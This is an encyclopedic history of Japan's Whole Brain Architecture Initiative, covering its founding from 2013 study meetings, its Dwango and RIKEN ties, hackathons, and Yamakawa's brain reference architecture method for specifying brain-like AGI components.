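# The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Japan's AI and AGI research community

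## From a study group to a nonprofit, 2013 to 2015

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) is a Japanese nonprofit organisation that promotes building human-like artificial general intelligence modelled on the brain. It was founded in August 2015 and grew out of public evening lectures on brain science and AI that three researchers started in December 2013. WBAI holds seminars and programming contests and supports other people's research. In the talk *Socially Beneficial Agents with Biologically Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, WBAI staff member Arakawa (2019) said that the organisation basically does no research and development of its own.

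Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can acquire and use a broad range of skills, as people do, whereas most AI systems of the early 2010s did one job each. This definition follows *Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence*, a short survey for a Japanese audience by Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise (2014), and does not require the machine to be brain-like. The survey covered six lines of work towards AGI, including imitation of the brain, robotics, machine learning and a purely mathematical theory of ideal agents.

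### The whole brain architecture approach

The whole brain architecture (WBA) approach is to build AGI by combining machine-learning modules in the way the brain combines its regions. Takahashi, Itaya and colleagues gave a detailed early statement of it in *Design and Development of a Generic Software Platform for Cognitive Computing*, presented at the 2015 annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). The central hypothesis of what they called the WBA project was that the brain works by combining learning machines, each with a well-defined function, in a fixed way, and that engineers who copy this combination with artificial learning machines can build a general-purpose intelligence at or above the human level.

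That is a lot to assume, and Takahashi and colleagues named three points at which it might fail.

One is modularity, the idea that the brain divides into parts that compute independently. The brain's wiring gives some reason to doubt this. The cortex has about 200 million microcolumns (narrow vertical groups of neurons), each with about 60,000 connections, so if the wiring were random, a signal could pass between most pairs of columns in about two steps. But anatomists find separate units at every scale, from whole organs such as the cerebellum and the hippocampus to distinct visual areas within the neocortex and distinct fields within the hippocampus.

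The project assumes that a single computational principle can define each part of the brain, so nobody has to describe every neuron and connection. Even a modular brain would be hard to copy if no algorithm captured what each module does. The project also assumes that researchers will know all the necessary algorithms by the time they finish the architecture.

No single learning algorithm does anything much like human thought, and it is not obvious that a collection of them would. Takahashi and colleagues hoped that combining learning modules would produce cognitive functions that no module could easily produce alone, an effect they called non-additivity. They pointed to image-captioning systems from 2014, in which one neural network analyses a picture and passes its output to another that writes a sentence, but they conceded that these systems joined only two learners. They wrote that a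 persuasive case would need many demonstrations of the effect, preferably with three or more modules in a brain-like arrangement.

They proposed to test the hypothesis by building a brain-like architecture over roughly a decade, and they had begun to write the software. BriCA (Brain-inspired Computing Architecture) lets a programmer wrap any learning algorithm as a module with input ports, output ports and an internal state, and wire modules together. A scheduler runs each module at its own interval. The first version could not yet place modules inside other modules, although the brain has that kind of hierarchy. For a demonstration they ported CITTA, an agent architecture that one of them, Hiroshi Yamakawa, had presented in 1998, and set it to explore a maze. The demonstration showed that the platform ran, but did not test whether a brain-like arrangement of modules works better than any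 other.

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep beneath the cortex, are the clearest example of matching a brain region to an algorithm. In a January 2014 lecture, *大脳皮質と Deep Learning* ("The cerebral cortex and deep learning"), Yuuji Ichisugi of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) listed such matches and paired the basal ganglia with reinforcement learning (Ichisugi, 2014). In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in each situation. His slides for a much later lecture, *第37回 全脳アーキテクチャ勉強会* (Ichisugi, 2022), describe a similar process in the brain, where the striatum, on the input side of the basal ganglia, handles the values of actions and the midbrain supplies the error signal that corrects them. An engineer who accepts the match can use an existing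 algorithm for this part of the brain and concentrate on how it connects with the rest.

In the 2014 list, Ichisugi also matched the cerebellum with the perceptron, a simple neural network, and the hippocampus with a memory that recovers a whole pattern from a fragment. He was less sure about the prefrontal and language areas and put question marks after his suggestions for them. Still, he thought the set of models for the main organs was complete enough for researchers to start studying how the organs work together.

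The name of the approach is easily confused with whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain neuron by neuron. By Ichisugi's figures, the human cortex has about 50 areas, 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The WBA approach starts from the 50 areas and a handful of other organs, while emulation needs the neurons and synapses. Ichisugi thought it would be a long time before anyone could reproduce the brain's functions from microscopic findings alone, because so much at that level remains unknown. He wanted to fill the gaps with large-scale anatomy and computational models. In 2014 he had compared the plan to taking hints from birds to build a good aeroplane, and had warned that careless imitation of the brain would probably not perform well. The confusion evidently persisted, since BICA 2015's *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (2015), a programme page for an international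 conference on biologically inspired cognitive architectures, lists a panel discussion titled "Is WBA whole brain simulation?"

### The study meetings

The idea came out of conversations among Yamakawa, Ichisugi and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. According to *人工知能が人類を超える時、 何が起きるのか* (小野, 2015), an interview with Yamakawa for the advertising company Dentsu, Yamakawa began talking with the other two around the summer of 2013 about whether progress in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) and neuroscience had made a brain-like AI feasible.

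They had different backgrounds. Ichisugi had worked on programming languages until he turned to computational neuroscience in 2005. Matsuo had just co-written the introduction to a series on deep learning in JSAI's journal. Yamakawa had been at Fujitsu Laboratories since 1992, where he worked on joining neural networks together. From about 2007, he also took part in a study with the research institute RIKEN on intuition in players of shogi (Japanese chess). Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a report on a Tokyo event where Yamakawa spoke, traced his AGI activities in Japan to a visit to the 2012 AGI conference in Oxford.

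In December 2013 the three held the first WBA study meeting (*zen-nō ākitekucha benkyōkai*), and all three lectured. At the second, on an evening in January 2014, Ichisugi spoke first, followed by a vision scientist from the University of Tsukuba and an engineer from the machine-learning company Preferred Infrastructure, each for forty minutes. Yamakawa then chaired a half-hour panel before drinks, on topics that included what deep learning could not yet do. Ichisugi asked the audience for as many questions as possible and told them that they would need to do some reading before and after the meeting.

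Ichisugi's later slides list the first nine meetings with their speakers and rough attendance.

| Date | Theme | Speakers' institutions | Attendance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2013 | Purpose of the meetings | AIST, University of Tokyo, Fujitsu Laboratories | 100 |
| January 2014 | Cerebral cortex and deep learning | AIST, University of Tsukuba, Preferred Infrastructure | 250 |
| April 2014 | Hippocampus and robot mapping | Future University Hakodate, AIST, Fujitsu Laboratories | 200 |
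| June 2014 | Kansai meeting | AIST, University of Tokyo, Fujitsu Laboratories, the brain-imaging centre CiNet, RIKEN | 100 |
| July 2014 | Decision-making | AIST, Nara Women's University, Google Japan | 200 |
| July 2014 | Integrated architectures | Fuji Xerox, Tamagawa University, National Institute of Informatics | 170 |
| September 2014 | Emotion | Tamagawa University, Kyoto University, Jikei University, a private company | 200 |
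| November 2014 | Learning of time series | Yamaguchi University, University of Electro-Communications, Waseda University | 200 |
| February 2015 | Representation learning | University of Tokyo, AIST, Ritsumeikan University | 200 |

The rounded figures add up to about 1,620 attendances. Many people must have come more than once, so the number of individuals was smaller by an unknown amount. Still, an audience of 200 on a weekday evening was large for a subject that few Japanese researchers then pursued under its own name.

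The meetings combined neuroscience, psychology, robotics and machine learning, often around a single brain region or ability. The April 2014 meeting covered both the hippocampus, which helps animals navigate, and the technique robots use to map their surroundings while working out their own position. None of the three founders lectured at the sixth to ninth meetings, though Ichisugi spoke at the 37th. The series also attracted funding from outside the universities. Nobuo Kawakami, the chairman of the internet company Dwango, attended the third meeting. Yamakawa, who left Fujitsu in 2014 to direct Dwango AI Laboratory, told 小野 that Kawakami's attendance led to the laboratory's founding.

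### AGI inside the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence

Over the same months, AGI was becoming a subject that researchers could present at JSAI. Yamakawa knew the society well; a CV on the website of the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry lists him as JSAI's former chief editor. A 2014 issue of JSAI's journal included a translated roadmap to human-level AI, an article on the theory of general agents, and an account by Yamakawa and Ryutaro Ichise, of the National Institute of Informatics, about an AGI reading group they had set up. At that year's annual conference, Ichisugi presented a paper on the WBA approach as a route to AGI, in the same session in which Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise presented their survey.

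The survey was cautious about AGI. It described AGI as the original aim of AI research, which most researchers had abandoned for narrower problems when it proved too hard, but which had attracted interest again since the mid-2000s. Arakawa and colleagues still counted several old difficulties as open, including the frame problem (how a machine picks out the relevant facts in a reasonable time before it acts) and symbol grounding (how symbols get their meaning from contact with the world). They welcomed deep learning as an important advance in pattern recognition. They noted that experts had for decades predicted that AGI was a few decades away, and suggested that researchers instead list the cognitive functions an AGI needs and check which ones existing methods could supply. The survey mentioned the WBA approach in only a few lines, as something that Ichisugi and others had begun to consider.

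A year later, Takahashi and colleagues, including Arakawa and Yamakawa, took a quite different tone. They wrote that deep learning had essentially solved the basic problems of AI, including the frame problem and symbol grounding. They believed the largest obstacle to human-level AGI was gone, and said the WBA project aimed to complete AGI early and to do so from Japan.

As evidence, they cited a 2012 paper on learning visual features from large numbers of images. The paper bears on how a machine might form concepts from raw data, which had been a real obstacle, but much less on how a machine finds the relevant facts in a new situation. Their confidence in deep learning has proved well founded, but the brain-like arrangement of modules, which was the project's own contribution, has not had the same success. Looking back over a decade, Ichisugi listed among the changes that self-described brain-inspired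 AI had failed to take off, while methods that look little like a brain, including large language models, had succeeded. He suspected that the brain-inspired researchers had not understood both fields deeply enough.

Yamakawa badly wanted Japan not to fall behind, and he had an economic argument for this national aim. He told 小野 that Google could reinvest its advertising income in AI because better AI directly improved its advertising, and that Japan had produced no IT company with a similar business model.

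Takahashi and colleagues directed readers to a page on the web domain of SIG-AGI, JSAI's special interest group on AGI, for further information on the WBA project. The conference took place in the spring of 2015, before JSAI had officially recognised the group, which until then had met informally to survey AGI papers. The shared domain is evidence that the same people ran the project and the group, but it does not make the project a JSAI activity.

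SIG-AGI gained recognition in September 2015 and announced a founding symposium for the 30th of that month at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo (SIG-AGI, 2015). The event was free and less than two hours long, with a keynote by Ben Goertzel, the president of the international AGI Society. According to the announcement, the group was formed because AGI research was gaining momentum in Europe and America, deep learning had made a goal that once looked too difficult worth investing in, and researchers in Japan needed a body to support their work. Yamakawa chaired the group and Ichise was its chief secretary. The other two secretaries were Arakawa, who had followed Yamakawa to Dwango AI Laboratory, and Satoru Shimada of the robotics company ZMP. Of the four officers, all but Shimada had written the 2014 survey together.

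### The nonprofit

WBAI was a month old by then. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016) dates its founding to August 2015. In an interview with 小野 published on 17 August, Yamakawa was still planning to set it up "this autumn", probably because they spoke some time before publication.

The record is less exact about the founders than about the date. Dentsu-ho reported that the study group itself had incorporated as a nonprofit, and named Ichisugi, Matsuo and Yamakawa as the three who had launched the group in 2013. They are founders in the ordinary sense, though Dentsu-ho did not identify them as the people who signed the incorporation papers. Yamakawa became the organisation's representative.

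WBAI's legal form is the *tokutei hieiri katsudō hōjin*, usually translated as "specified nonprofit corporation". *脳を参考としてヒトのような汎用人工知能を開発する方法論を標準化* (2021), a University of Tokyo press release about Yamakawa's later work, uses the Japanese term. A 1998 law created this form for citizens' groups that work for the public benefit and do not distribute profits to their members. WBAI was therefore legally separate from JSAI, Dwango and the universities where its founders worked. It sought companies and other organizations as supporting members.

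Yamakawa gave two reasons for wanting such a body. He told 小野 that it should promote the technology's long-term development and use in the public interest. At the Tokyo event that Dentsu-ho covered, he argued that AI would affect society too much for AI specialists to think it through alone, and that an open community of many kinds of expert should develop AGI, much as internet users produce content together. The whole brain architecture approach suited this plan because a shared architecture lets separate groups work on separate modules. An open community fits less easily with the aim of finishing AGI first and in Japan. In 2016, Arakawa and Yamakawa stated WBAI's purpose as supporting research towards AI with human-like cognitive abilities through the study of the brain's entire architecture, and they did not mention a national race.

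## Dwango, RIKEN, hackathons and young researchers, 2015 to 2019

WBAI started with few resources of its own and relied heavily on Dwango AI Laboratory in its first years. Yamakawa continued to direct the laboratory while he chaired WBAI. Dwango is best known for the video site Niconico.

### Dwango AI Laboratory

In *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?*, the English version of the 2015 Dentsu interview, Ono quotes Yamakawa as saying that the laboratory was founded to help leave behind AI that would assist the next generation. This purpose is broad enough to cover almost any research. Yamakawa also said that WBAI would conduct foundational research and development as well as build a community. By 2019, Arakawa was describing WBAI as doing basically no research and development, and the laboratory had done much of the technical work.

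Dwango AI Laboratory and WBAI shared people. *Whole brain architecture development based on connectomes*, a paper for JSAI's 2017 conference, lists four authors, Mizutani, Ueno, Arakawa and Yamakawa, all affiliated with both bodies. The contact address is the laboratory's office in Tokyo. Dwango was therefore paying for at least some of the research that appeared under WBAI's name. The shared staff do not show whether Dwango also gave WBAI money or signed an agreement with it.

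### BriCA and Life in Silico

The group's main software was BriCA, the platform for connecting learning modules, and Life in Silico (LIS), a virtual world in which an AI agent can learn. Both featured at ICONIP 2016, an international conference on neural information processing. The programme from the Asia Pacific Neural Network Society (APNNS) lists two sessions on the whole brain architecture.

The BriCA paper had seven authors. Kotone Itaya and Masaru Tomita came from Keio University, Koichi Takahashi from RIKEN, Masayoshi Nakamura and Yamakawa from Dwango, and Moriyoshi Koizumi from the company Open Collector. Only Arakawa was listed under WBAI.

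The collaborators came from five organisations but were more closely connected than their affiliations suggest. Yamakawa chaired WBAI, and Takahashi was a vice-chair alongside Matsuo. Arakawa had been at the Dwango laboratory a year earlier. Yamakawa also co-wrote five of the ten papers in the two sessions and chaired both sessions with Takashi Omori of Tamagawa University. Ichisugi, Matsuo and Ichise were among the other authors. Only two papers, one from the University of Southern California and one from Kindai University, came from people with no obvious connection to the group.

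Nakamura and Yamakawa presented LIS as a step "toward democratic AGI". LIS connects an agent to the game engine Unity, so anyone who can build a game level can build a learning environment for an AI. In a remote lecture for Kobe University in January 2017, Yamakawa explained why he wanted such a tool. He said a learning system needs data, computing power and experts (Yamakawa 2017, *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ*). He argued that computing power was becoming a commodity and experts mattered less than before, so the remaining need was data, which a simulator can generate. He described LIS as a simulator for the thousand days in which an AI grows to the age of three.

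Mizutani and colleagues described how the two programs would work together in a simulated mouse. The mouse runs through a Y-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. Just before the fork, it crosses one of two equally likely floor textures, and the texture indicates which arm holds the reward. A wall hides the reward until the mouse has chosen an arm.

The mouse has two cameras. The one on its head has 227 by 227 pixels and serves as its eyes. The other has only 10 by 10 pixels and points at the floor to stand in for touch, with lighter and darker greys representing bumps and flat patches. Convolutional neural networks, a common type of image-processing network, turn the pictures into simpler features. These networks are meant to represent the brain's visual and touch areas. The features go to a module meant to represent the basal ganglia. The module uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement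 learning, to choose between turning left, turning right and moving forward.

The team planned to connect the modules according to the brain's wiring. It used the Allen Mouse Brain Connectivity Atlas, a public database of 2,279 experiments in which neuroscientists injected a tracer into a mouse's brain and recorded where it spread. Mizutani and colleagues selected 104 of the atlas's 295 regions, in the neocortex, thalamus, basal ganglia and hippocampus, and estimated the strength of each connection from the volume of tissue the tracer had reached. For the neocortex, they also worked out which connections carry signals forward from the senses and which carry them back.

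They planned to judge the simulated mouse by roughly the same criteria as a real one, such as the time it took to reach the goal, but the paper includes no learning results. Success in the maze would not have proved much about the approach, because an engineer could have built a system for it without using mouse brain anatomy. DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, had already combined the same components, a convolutional network and Q-learning, to play Atari games.

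### The ties to RIKEN

Takahashi, a computational biologist who later also worked on AI safety, was the main link to RIKEN, Japan's largest public research institute. He led the 2015 paper that introduced BriCA. From 2017 to 2021 he held a public research grant with direct costs of 85.15 million yen. *Proposal and Demonstration of Asynchronous Parallel Information Processing Architecture* (Takahashi, 2022) is the final account of the funded work. Yamakawa was his co-investigator, this time as a visiting researcher at the University of Tokyo's medical school.

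The project was a response to a practical weakness of neural networks. They normally learn by backpropagation, which sends the error in the final output back through the whole network. The layers therefore have to wait for one another, and the work is hard to spread over many processors. The brain uses slow, unreliable neurons that run in parallel without a central coordinator. Takahashi wanted software that could work in a similar way, and the plan included giving BriCA the nested modules that its first version lacked.

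The clearest technical result was a way of training each layer separately. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the method was nearly as accurate as conventional ones and ran very efficiently in parallel. The team also tested it in parallel on machines with several graphics processors and on the supercomputer Fugaku. The method is useful engineering, but it draws little on how the brain combines its regions.

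The attempt to model the neocortex went less well. The team specified a standard piece of cortex with five kinds of input and three kinds of output, then tried to meet the specification with a layered network that predicts sequences. The network reproduced most of the required external behaviour, but its internal structure was too complicated for a piece of neocortex. Takahashi reported that this limited how biologically plausible the network could become.

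The grant supported Takahashi and Yamakawa as researchers, and WBAI was not a party to it. The undated CV from BCCI, the Bulgarian chamber of commerce, also lists Yamakawa as a visiting researcher at RIKEN's Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP), one of six academic positions he held alongside his job at Dwango. No formal agreement between RIKEN and WBAI is known, and their connection consisted of a shared vice-chair, a joint grant and a visiting post.

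### The change of strategy in 2016

WBAI initially planned to rely on professional researchers but could not find enough in Japan. In 2015 it was looking for collaborators around the world. People from WBAI and SIG-AGI were also talking with AGI researchers abroad about setting up a nonprofit to counterbalance the large companies, above all Google. OpenAI launched in December 2015 with much the same aim, which seems to have ended the talks.

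WBAI had planned for the long term, but some of its people now had a more pressing worry, that DeepMind would reach AGI much sooner and by a rather similar route. Arakawa wrote a memo on how this might happen by 2018. In his Kobe lecture, Yamakawa quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, as saying in July 2016 that the goal for the year was to build a rat-level AI. Mizutani and colleagues had also chosen rodents as their first target, because neuroscientists know so much about them. DeepMind did not reach AGI by 2018, but by then the worry had helped to change WBAI's plans.

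The new direction came from a hackathon, a short event at which programmers build something together. Dwango AI Laboratory held one on LIS in April 2016, and about 150 people came. WBAI took this as a sign that hobbyist engineers might do some of the work it could not find researchers to do. In July, WBAI held another hackathon on PredNet, a network that learns by predicting the next frame of a video. It also founded SIG-WBA, a developer community that belonged to WBAI, not to JSAI as its name might suggest.

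Members of SIG-WBA talked online and met every second Wednesday, with a video link for people outside Tokyo. They could work on virtual environments, test learning modules, build agents with human-like abilities or write tools for analysing neuroscience data. Yamakawa's target was 10,000 engineers. He hoped that they would enjoy themselves and improve their skills, and that companies would benefit from what they learned. He suggested that if enough people built on a shared architecture, they might one day find that AGI was finished.

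Yamakawa had set out the reasoning behind this a few months earlier in *汎用性の創発を脳に学ぶために* (2016), an article for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan. He argued that the brain is useful for coordinating a large and scattered team. If everyone agrees to prefer the design closer to the brain, they have a way to settle disagreements, and their modules are more likely to fit together later. They can also check the list of brain functions to see what they have forgotten. But he conceded that a full understanding of the brain's mechanisms was probably many years away, so developers could still disagree about which design was closer.

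Yamakawa also explained in the article why he thought AGI research needed to draw on the brain. Deep learning works well when there is plenty of data for a task. A general system must deal with so many tasks that data for some of them will be scarce, and it often has no time to collect more. It then has to combine things it already knows, which requires deduction. Classical AI performs deduction on symbols, whereas neural networks store knowledge as patterns of numbers. Yamakawa thought researchers could either connect the patterns to symbols or find a way to reason with the patterns directly. He hoped neuroscience would suggest how, though he had not yet seen any research that linked the second method to the brain.

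Yamakawa could make this case from inside the AI establishment. The author's note to the article lists him as deputy chief editor of JSAI in August 2016. By the time of his BCCI CV, he had finished his term as chief editor but was still running the Dwango laboratory, so the term probably fell between late 2016 and 2019. The editorship was a personal appointment and gave WBAI no formal standing in the society.

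### What the hackathons produced

WBAI held its first numbered hackathon in September 2015 and its second on 8–10 October 2016. The fifth took place online. Its CodaLab competition page, *The 5th Whole Brain Architecture Hackathon*, shows that it opened in February 2020 and closed in November 2021. Entrants had to submit their complete code and a trained agent. The organiser's account was called "WM_Hackathon", so the theme was presumably working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time.

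The main result of the 2016 events was the developer community. In his Kobe lecture, Yamakawa described its meetings and projects in some detail but did not name any finished brain module that came from a hackathon. The audience of 150 was also far short of 10,000 engineers.

Two other problems were clear by the end of 2016. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook had released their own learning environments, which helped hobbyists but made LIS less distinctive, and WBAI did not have enough people to try them all. The more serious problem was that WBAI had not yet produced the basic brain-like architecture into which everyone's modules were supposed to fit, so a volunteer who wrote a good model of the hippocampus would have had nothing to connect it to. The atlas work of 2017 was an early attempt to fill that gap.

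### The young researchers' group

Masahiko Osawa founded the WBA young researchers' group (*wakate no kai*) in August 2014, a year before WBAI was founded, when he was a fourth-year undergraduate at Keio University. In a magazine interview published by Keio, *日本が世界に誇る「HAI」のテクノロジーで人に寄り添う「ドラえもんを本気でつくる」* (2026), he says he had wanted to build Doraemon, the robot cat from the manga, since before primary school, and that adults had laughed at him for it. He began going to the WBA study meetings after hearing Yamakawa speak at an AI symposium at Keio. There he gathered the younger participants into a group that included people from neuroscience, psychology and design as well as AI.

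The group thus grew out of the study meetings, and WBAI cannot have founded it. In his 2017 lecture, Yamakawa likewise mentioned the group as part of the history of the meetings. He also said that a related Facebook group had more than 3,600 members as of October 2016. The size of the young researchers' group itself is uncertain, as is its programme of seminars. The 2026 interview mentions only its founding, so it is also unclear whether the group still meets.

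Osawa soon became part of the research circle around WBAI. At ICONIP 2016 he was a co-author of Yamakawa and Matsuo's paper on the WBA approach and first author of another on working memory. The programme lists Osawa and his two co-authors on the working-memory paper, Yamakawa and Michita Imai (Osawa's supervisor at Keio), under a single affiliation, "Keio University / Dwango AI Laboratory", so the listing does not establish that Osawa had a post at Dwango. In 2018 he presented a paper at JSAI's conference with Takahashi, Arakawa, Yamakawa and others.

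After his doctorate in 2020, he joined Nihon University, where he became head of a research centre that year and an associate professor in 2023. His field is human-agent interaction, the study of how people and robots or AI systems work together. He thinks it will be hard to build a robot that people feel has a heart with deep learning alone, and that a robot needs less technical ability if the people around it help. At first he avoided giving his robots language, since fluent words might hide how little was behind them. Large language models changed his mind because he felt they had captured something essential about intelligence. He plans to complete the Doraemon project in 2044.

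### The end of the Dwango laboratory

Yamakawa's time at Dwango ended in 2019. In *Activity Report for 2019*, a review of the year at Matsuo's laboratory, Shimizu (2019) gives Yamakawa's term as director as 2014 to 2019 and welcomes him as a new member. The Dwango laboratory probably closed at about the same time. Its name still appeared among the affiliations on papers at JSAI's conference in June 2019, although authors write such papers months in advance. Dwango's current *Technology/Development* page lists its machine-learning research under a different name, Dwango Media Village. The work there includes recommendations for Niconico, an AI that plays mahjong and a voice converter, all much closer to the company's products than a model of the brain would be.

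Dwango is not known to have given a public reason for the closure, but the company was in upheaval. *Nobuo Kawakami Steps Down as Kadokawa Dwango President* (Ressler, 2019) reports that in February 2019 Kawakami gave up the presidency of Dwango's parent company and his seat on Dwango's board, and that Dwango's president also resigned. The group also announced a restructuring that would make Dwango a subsidiary of the publisher Kadokawa. Kawakami's interest in the study meetings had led to the laboratory's creation, so the laboratory may well have lost its protector when he left, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

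## The University of Tokyo, brain reference data and SIG-AGI, 2019 to 2026

Yamakawa moved from Dwango to Yutaka Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo in 2019. WBAI still lacked a basic architecture that volunteers could fit their modules into, and over the next two years he worked out a procedure for writing one.

### Matsuo's laboratory

Japan's national database of research grants lists Yamakawa as a visiting researcher at the University of Tokyo's medical school in fiscal 2021. From fiscal 2022 it lists him at the university's Graduate School of Engineering, where Matsuo is a professor, first as a project researcher and a year later as a principal researcher. The database takes past posts from grant records, so he may have held the medical school and engineering posts at the same time for a while. In fiscal 2025 he also had posts at RIKEN, Tamagawa University and the University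 of Electro-Communications.

The University of Tokyo laboratory's list of output, *Publications*, includes two newspaper pieces and a television item by Yamakawa from 2023 and 2024, all about advanced AI.

Matsuo's formal role in WBAI was vice-chair, and in 2019 he was still one of the three named organisers of the study meetings. According to his University of Tokyo laboratory profile, *Yutaka Matsuo*, he has chaired the AI Strategy Conference since 2023 and has been an outside director of SoftBank Group since 2019. These posts make him much more prominent than anyone else connected with WBAI, but he holds them personally, and they give the nonprofit no role in government or at SoftBank.

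Yamakawa and Matsuo also presented a paper with Ayako Fukawa at JSAI's 2022 conference (Yamakawa, Fukawa and Matsuo, 2022). Fukawa gave WBAI as her affiliation, Matsuo gave the university, and Yamakawa gave both. In 2023, Yamakawa and Matsuo co-authored two conference presentations, one on reverse-engineering a wide range of brain regions and the other on a database of descriptions of brain regions and their connections, taken from scientific papers. The database used "dialogue prompts", which suggests that a language model extracted the descriptions.

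For other people, the only evidence is a shared affiliation. Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) presented a paper at JSAI's 2025 conference, and three of its four authors listed both the university and WBAI. Yamakawa also has a public grant for 2022 to 2026 to analyse changes in behaviour using brain reference data, but the university hosts it. WBAI and the laboratory have no known formal agreement or joint course.

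### From anatomy to a specification

*The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) set out the new procedure. The neuroscience literature is too large for one designer to absorb, and few people who know it well can also write software. Yamakawa therefore proposed the brain reference architecture (BRA), a structured description of the brain that engineers can use as a design specification. It links the brain information flow, a map of the wiring, to the hypothetical component diagram, which shows what each part of the map might compute and what the parts send to one another.

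The work begins with a map of the brain's anatomy. Its smallest unit is the uniform circuit, a group of neurons of one type in one place. A neuron recognises chemically which type of neuron is contacting it, so an engineer can treat the whole group as the source of a single variable. Yamakawa thought a map of whole organs, such as the hippocampus, would be too coarse to reproduce behaviour, and one that included the chemistry inside each neuron would be too complicated to build and run.

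For each circuit, a contributor records the species, the number of cells, the chemical the cells release, and whether they excite or inhibit their targets. For each connection, they record where it starts and ends and roughly how many fibres it has. Much of this information does not exist for humans, so Yamakawa uses human data mainly for the neocortex and takes much of the rest from rodents and other primates.

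The contributor then has to work out what the circuits do. Neuroscientists usually look for activity that rises and falls with something they can observe, such as a reward or the animal's location. This works best close to the senses and muscles. In most of the brain, the activity mixes too many kinds of information to have an obvious meaning. Wiring data cover nearly the whole brain, at least in rodents, so Yamakawa proposed using the wiring to narrow down the possible functions. He called this Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID), and it has three steps:

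1. Choose a region, map its wiring and decide what the region does as a whole, which Yamakawa calls its top-level function. Check that some set of components could turn the region's inputs into its outputs.
2. Break the top-level function into smaller functions in as many ways as possible. Each smaller function needs a circuit to perform it, and each exchange of data needs a connection to carry it.
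3. Reject the candidates that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development. Write the functions in a surviving candidate onto the wiring map.

Yamakawa's worked example is the basal ganglia, whose top-level function is to learn from rewards which action to take. He breaks this down with a standard method called actor-critic reinforcement learning. One part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow. When the prediction is wrong, both learn from the temporal-difference (TD) error:

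TD error = reward + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old situation

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the critic valued the old situation at 4. The animal acts, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation the critic values at 5. If γ is 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 1.5. The result was better than predicted, so the program raises its estimate of the old situation and becomes more likely to repeat the action.

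Yamakawa matches four circuits in the diagram with four software components. For example, the matrix, a compartment of the striatum, corresponds to the component that calculates the values of actions. The substantia nigra pars compacta, a cluster of cells in the midbrain, corresponds to the component that calculates the TD error, and its dopamine signal corresponds to the error itself. An engineer who doesn't know what dopamine is can still see which modules to write and what each must receive and send.

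This example explains the notation well but is a weak test of the method, because neuroscientists had matched the basal ganglia with actor-critic learning years earlier. Regions without an accepted algorithm are a better test. The first SCID result, from 2020, was a hypothesis about which part of the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, tracks an animal's position from its own movements. *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa, 2021) applied the BRA approach to the hippocampus and neighbouring regions. *Brain-inspired probabilistic generative model for double articulation analysis of spoken language* (2022) used the same approach to propose where the brain divides speech into words and their component sounds.

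Engineers who implement a diagram begin with a simple rule-based stand-in for every component. Once the whole system runs, they replace the stand-ins with learning modules one at a time. Learning modules often behave differently than their designer intended, and the problem gets much worse when several learn at once.

Reviewers check whether the specification agrees with the neuroscience, and developers check whether the software follows the specification. Software can follow its specification perfectly and still be nothing like the brain, so a lot depends on the reviewers. Yamakawa would let the database hold specifications that contradict one another, provided each meets the inspection criteria. That is reasonable while there is too little evidence to decide between them, but engineers then have to choose which one to implement.

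A program written from one diagram does one kind of task, and a collection of such programs is not AGI. Merging them was the hardest part, and in 2021 it was still only a plan. Yamakawa hoped to find modules in different programs that represented the same brain region, then either keep the more faithful one or design a replacement with the strengths of both. His roadmap started with a wiring map and component diagrams for almost the whole brain, followed by integrated software and tests in a virtual world.

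### What this changed in WBAI's teaching

In October 2019, Arakawa was already describing a whole-brain reference architecture as WBAI's main research focus, and said it would connect neuroscientists with engineers. WBAI also ran seminars and hackathons and promoted the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which AI agents tried tests inspired by animal cognition. WBAI offered $4,000 for the most biologically plausible entry.

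The BRA method changed what people had to learn. People who know the brain have to learn a common notation, and WBAI wrote a manual for preparing the data. Engineers need much less neuroscience than the early study meetings required. Fewer people therefore need both kinds of knowledge, but whoever writes the component diagrams still has to understand both the anatomy and what a programmer can use.

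### Meetings, workshops and an award

The study meetings continued alongside this work. The 26th took place on 20 March 2019 at a Panasonic laboratory in Tokyo, according to an announcement on the events site game-creators.jp, *第26回 WBA勉強会* (2019). It had 100 places, most of them free and allocated by lottery. The theme was the free energy principle, a theory that brains work by reducing the errors in their own predictions. The organisers wanted to know whether the principle could supply a single goal for an AI that must do many different tasks.

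The same announcement lists Dwango, Toyota, Panasonic, Toshiba and IP Partners as founding supporting members of WBAI. Dwango therefore had a formal tie to the nonprofit as well as shared staff. Its support for the research may have continued after Yamakawa left the company, since his 2021 paper, published after he left, acknowledges Dwango's funding.

The 37th meeting, on the circuits of the cerebral cortex, was in February 2023. A slide in Ichisugi's lecture is dated 17 February 2022, but this must be a mistake because he also mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. WBAI and its predecessors held about five meetings a year up to March 2019 and fewer than three a year from then until the 37th. The pandemic may account for some of the drop. It is unclear whether there have been any meetings since the 37th.

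The committee that ran the study meetings organised the first international WBA workshop on 16 July 2024. Yamakawa (2024), in *[Call for Participants] 1st International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* announced three hours of free online talks in English. Kenji Doya, a neuroscientist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, was to give the keynote on a national digital brain project. The programme also had four shorter talks and a tutorial on building BRA data.

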